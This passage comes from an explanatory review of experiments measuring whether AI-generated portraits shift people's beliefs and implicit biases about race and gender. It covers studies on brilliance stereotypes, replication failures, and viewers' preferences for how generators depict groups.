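Among people who saw the patterns, the share of choices that went to White men fell slightly, from 28.4% to 27.3%. The pictures therefore raised the share by about seven percentage points relative to this group (95% interval roughly 1 to 13 points). Cohen's d, the difference between the groups divided by the typical spread among individuals, was 0.46. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. A follow-up experiment with a slightly different task replicated the result.

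The experiment shows that skewed pictures can affect judgments about race and gender together, even when people see each picture only briefly. With men and women combined, White people's share of the choices rose from 47% to 53%, while the shares of Asian and Black people fell. But these percentages don't measure how common participants thought each group was among managers. Someone who believed that White men were only slightly more common than any other group could sensibly click on the White man every time, so choices could change a lot after a small change in belief, or stay the same after a large one.

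Participants also knew that the pictures were AI-generated images of financial managers, so some may have treated them as information about who does that job. A portrait of "a person" doesn't suggest who holds a particular job. Glickman and Sharot measured the effect only immediately after participants saw the pictures, and they say further research is needed to find out how long it lasts.

#### Gender and brilliance

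Sim and colleagues tested gender, not race, but their study is the largest and has the most useful range of conditions. Participants thought they were evaluating a new image generator. They chose job titles such as "physicist" or "nurse" from a list and got four pictures for each. The researchers controlled how many of the four showed men and how many showed women.

Afterwards the participants took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort words into categories. Someone who is faster when "men" and "brilliance" share a key than when "women" and "brilliance" do gets a positive score. The average scores in the first study, with 833 people, were:

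| Pictures of the 12 jobs | Average score | Effect compared with no job pictures (d) |
|---|---|---|
| None, only objects such as books | 0.20 | – |
| All four match the stereotype | 0.18 | 0.05 lower |
| Three of four match the stereotype | 0.15 | 0.13 lower |
| Two men and two women | 0.22 | 0.07 higher |
| All four contradict the stereotype | 0.10 | 0.29 lower |

Stereotyped pictures didn't increase implicit bias. For the most stereotyped set, the upper end of the 95% interval was an increase of 0.16 in d, a small effect. Only the pictures that contradicted the stereotype significantly changed implicit bias, and they reduced it. The pictures didn't significantly affect how strongly participants openly agreed that men are more often brilliant.

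The reduction did not replicate well. People who saw the contradicting pictures showed a reduction of 0.29 in the first study and 0.13 in the second, relative to people who saw only objects, but an increase of 0.08 in the third. Weighting the three studies by sample size gives an average reduction of about 0.11, with a margin of error of about 0.12, so the true effect could be zero. Sim and colleagues suggest that people may have been tired of news about diversity when the third study took place, in February 2025, but chance is at least as good an explanation.

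Like AlDahoul's study of race, this one found no increase in bias after people saw pictures that matched their expectations. Sim and colleagues think a brief exposure may not be enough to strengthen an already strong association. They also cite earlier research on Google image search, in which people who saw stereotyped results for a job favoured men more in hiring decisions. If generated portraits had a similar effect on hiring by race, this representational harm would also lead people to lose job opportunities.

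#### Months of use instead of minutes

The charge of erasure is about a pattern that people absorb over years, but these experiments lasted minutes. Sim and colleagues retested some participants from their first study about ten weeks later, without showing them any more pictures. The retest can show whether an effect fades, but not whether it builds up with repeated exposure.

Another experiment by Glickman and Sharot shows how a bias can grow with repetition. Fifty people judged whether groups of faces looked more happy or more sad, and after each judgment they saw the answer of an AI that chose "sad" too often. The share of groups they called sad in their first judgments, before seeing the AI's answer, rose from 51% in the first round to 61% in the sixth and last, though exactly half of the groups were sad. Portraits may have a weaker effect, because they don't give viewers answers to questions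 about race as the AI did about the faces.

Sim and colleagues also found that people who used image generators more often tended to hold more sexist views, with correlations between about 0.13 and 0.21 in their second study. The pictures could be the cause, but people with sexist views might also be more likely to use the generators.

Researchers could test erasure directly by having people use an image generator for ordinary purposes for several months, giving one group a generator with a strong White default and another group one with a varied mix. They could then ask people to estimate the racial make-up of their country. A third group should have no generator, because if a White default mainly keeps existing beliefs in place, its users' estimates would differ from those of the varied group but not from those of the group without a generator.

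### People who notice that they are missing

None of the three teams measured how people are affected when portraits leave out their group. AlDahoul and colleagues suggest a possible harm based on social comparison theory, which holds that people judge themselves partly by comparison with others. Seeing only limited or stereotyped versions of their own group might lower people's self-esteem or sense of belonging. This is still a hypothesis, because the team's experiments measured only beliefs about others.

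Sim and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan of how people of different genders and nationalities experienced Stable Diffusion's pictures. Its title begins "I Don't See Myself Represented Here at All". Under Chien and Danks's broad definition, distress at not seeing oneself represented is a harm even if it doesn't lead to any change in behaviour. Such reports are good evidence that some users notice and mind, but not of how many do, because people who agree to discuss representation with a researcher may care about it more than most. Participants asked to examine a whole set of pictures may also notice a pattern they would otherwise have missed.

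*Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (2025) also combined an audit with a qualitative study of users. It covered 100 prompts about places, jobs and personal qualities on three commercial generators. The researchers studied how users perceived stereotypes in the pictures, so the paper is more relevant to how generators portray groups than to whether a group appears in portraits of people in general.

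Viewers also disagree about what they want to see. In their third study, Sim and colleagues asked 525 people how a generator should divide its pictures of a job between men and women. Of these, 44% wanted the real proportions, 32% wanted equal numbers, and 18% said it didn't matter. Another 4% wanted pictures that counteract inequality, and about 1% wanted the generator to exaggerate existing differences.

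Women who had just seen balanced or counter-stereotypical pictures were more likely to prefer equal numbers, while most men preferred the real proportions whatever they had seen.
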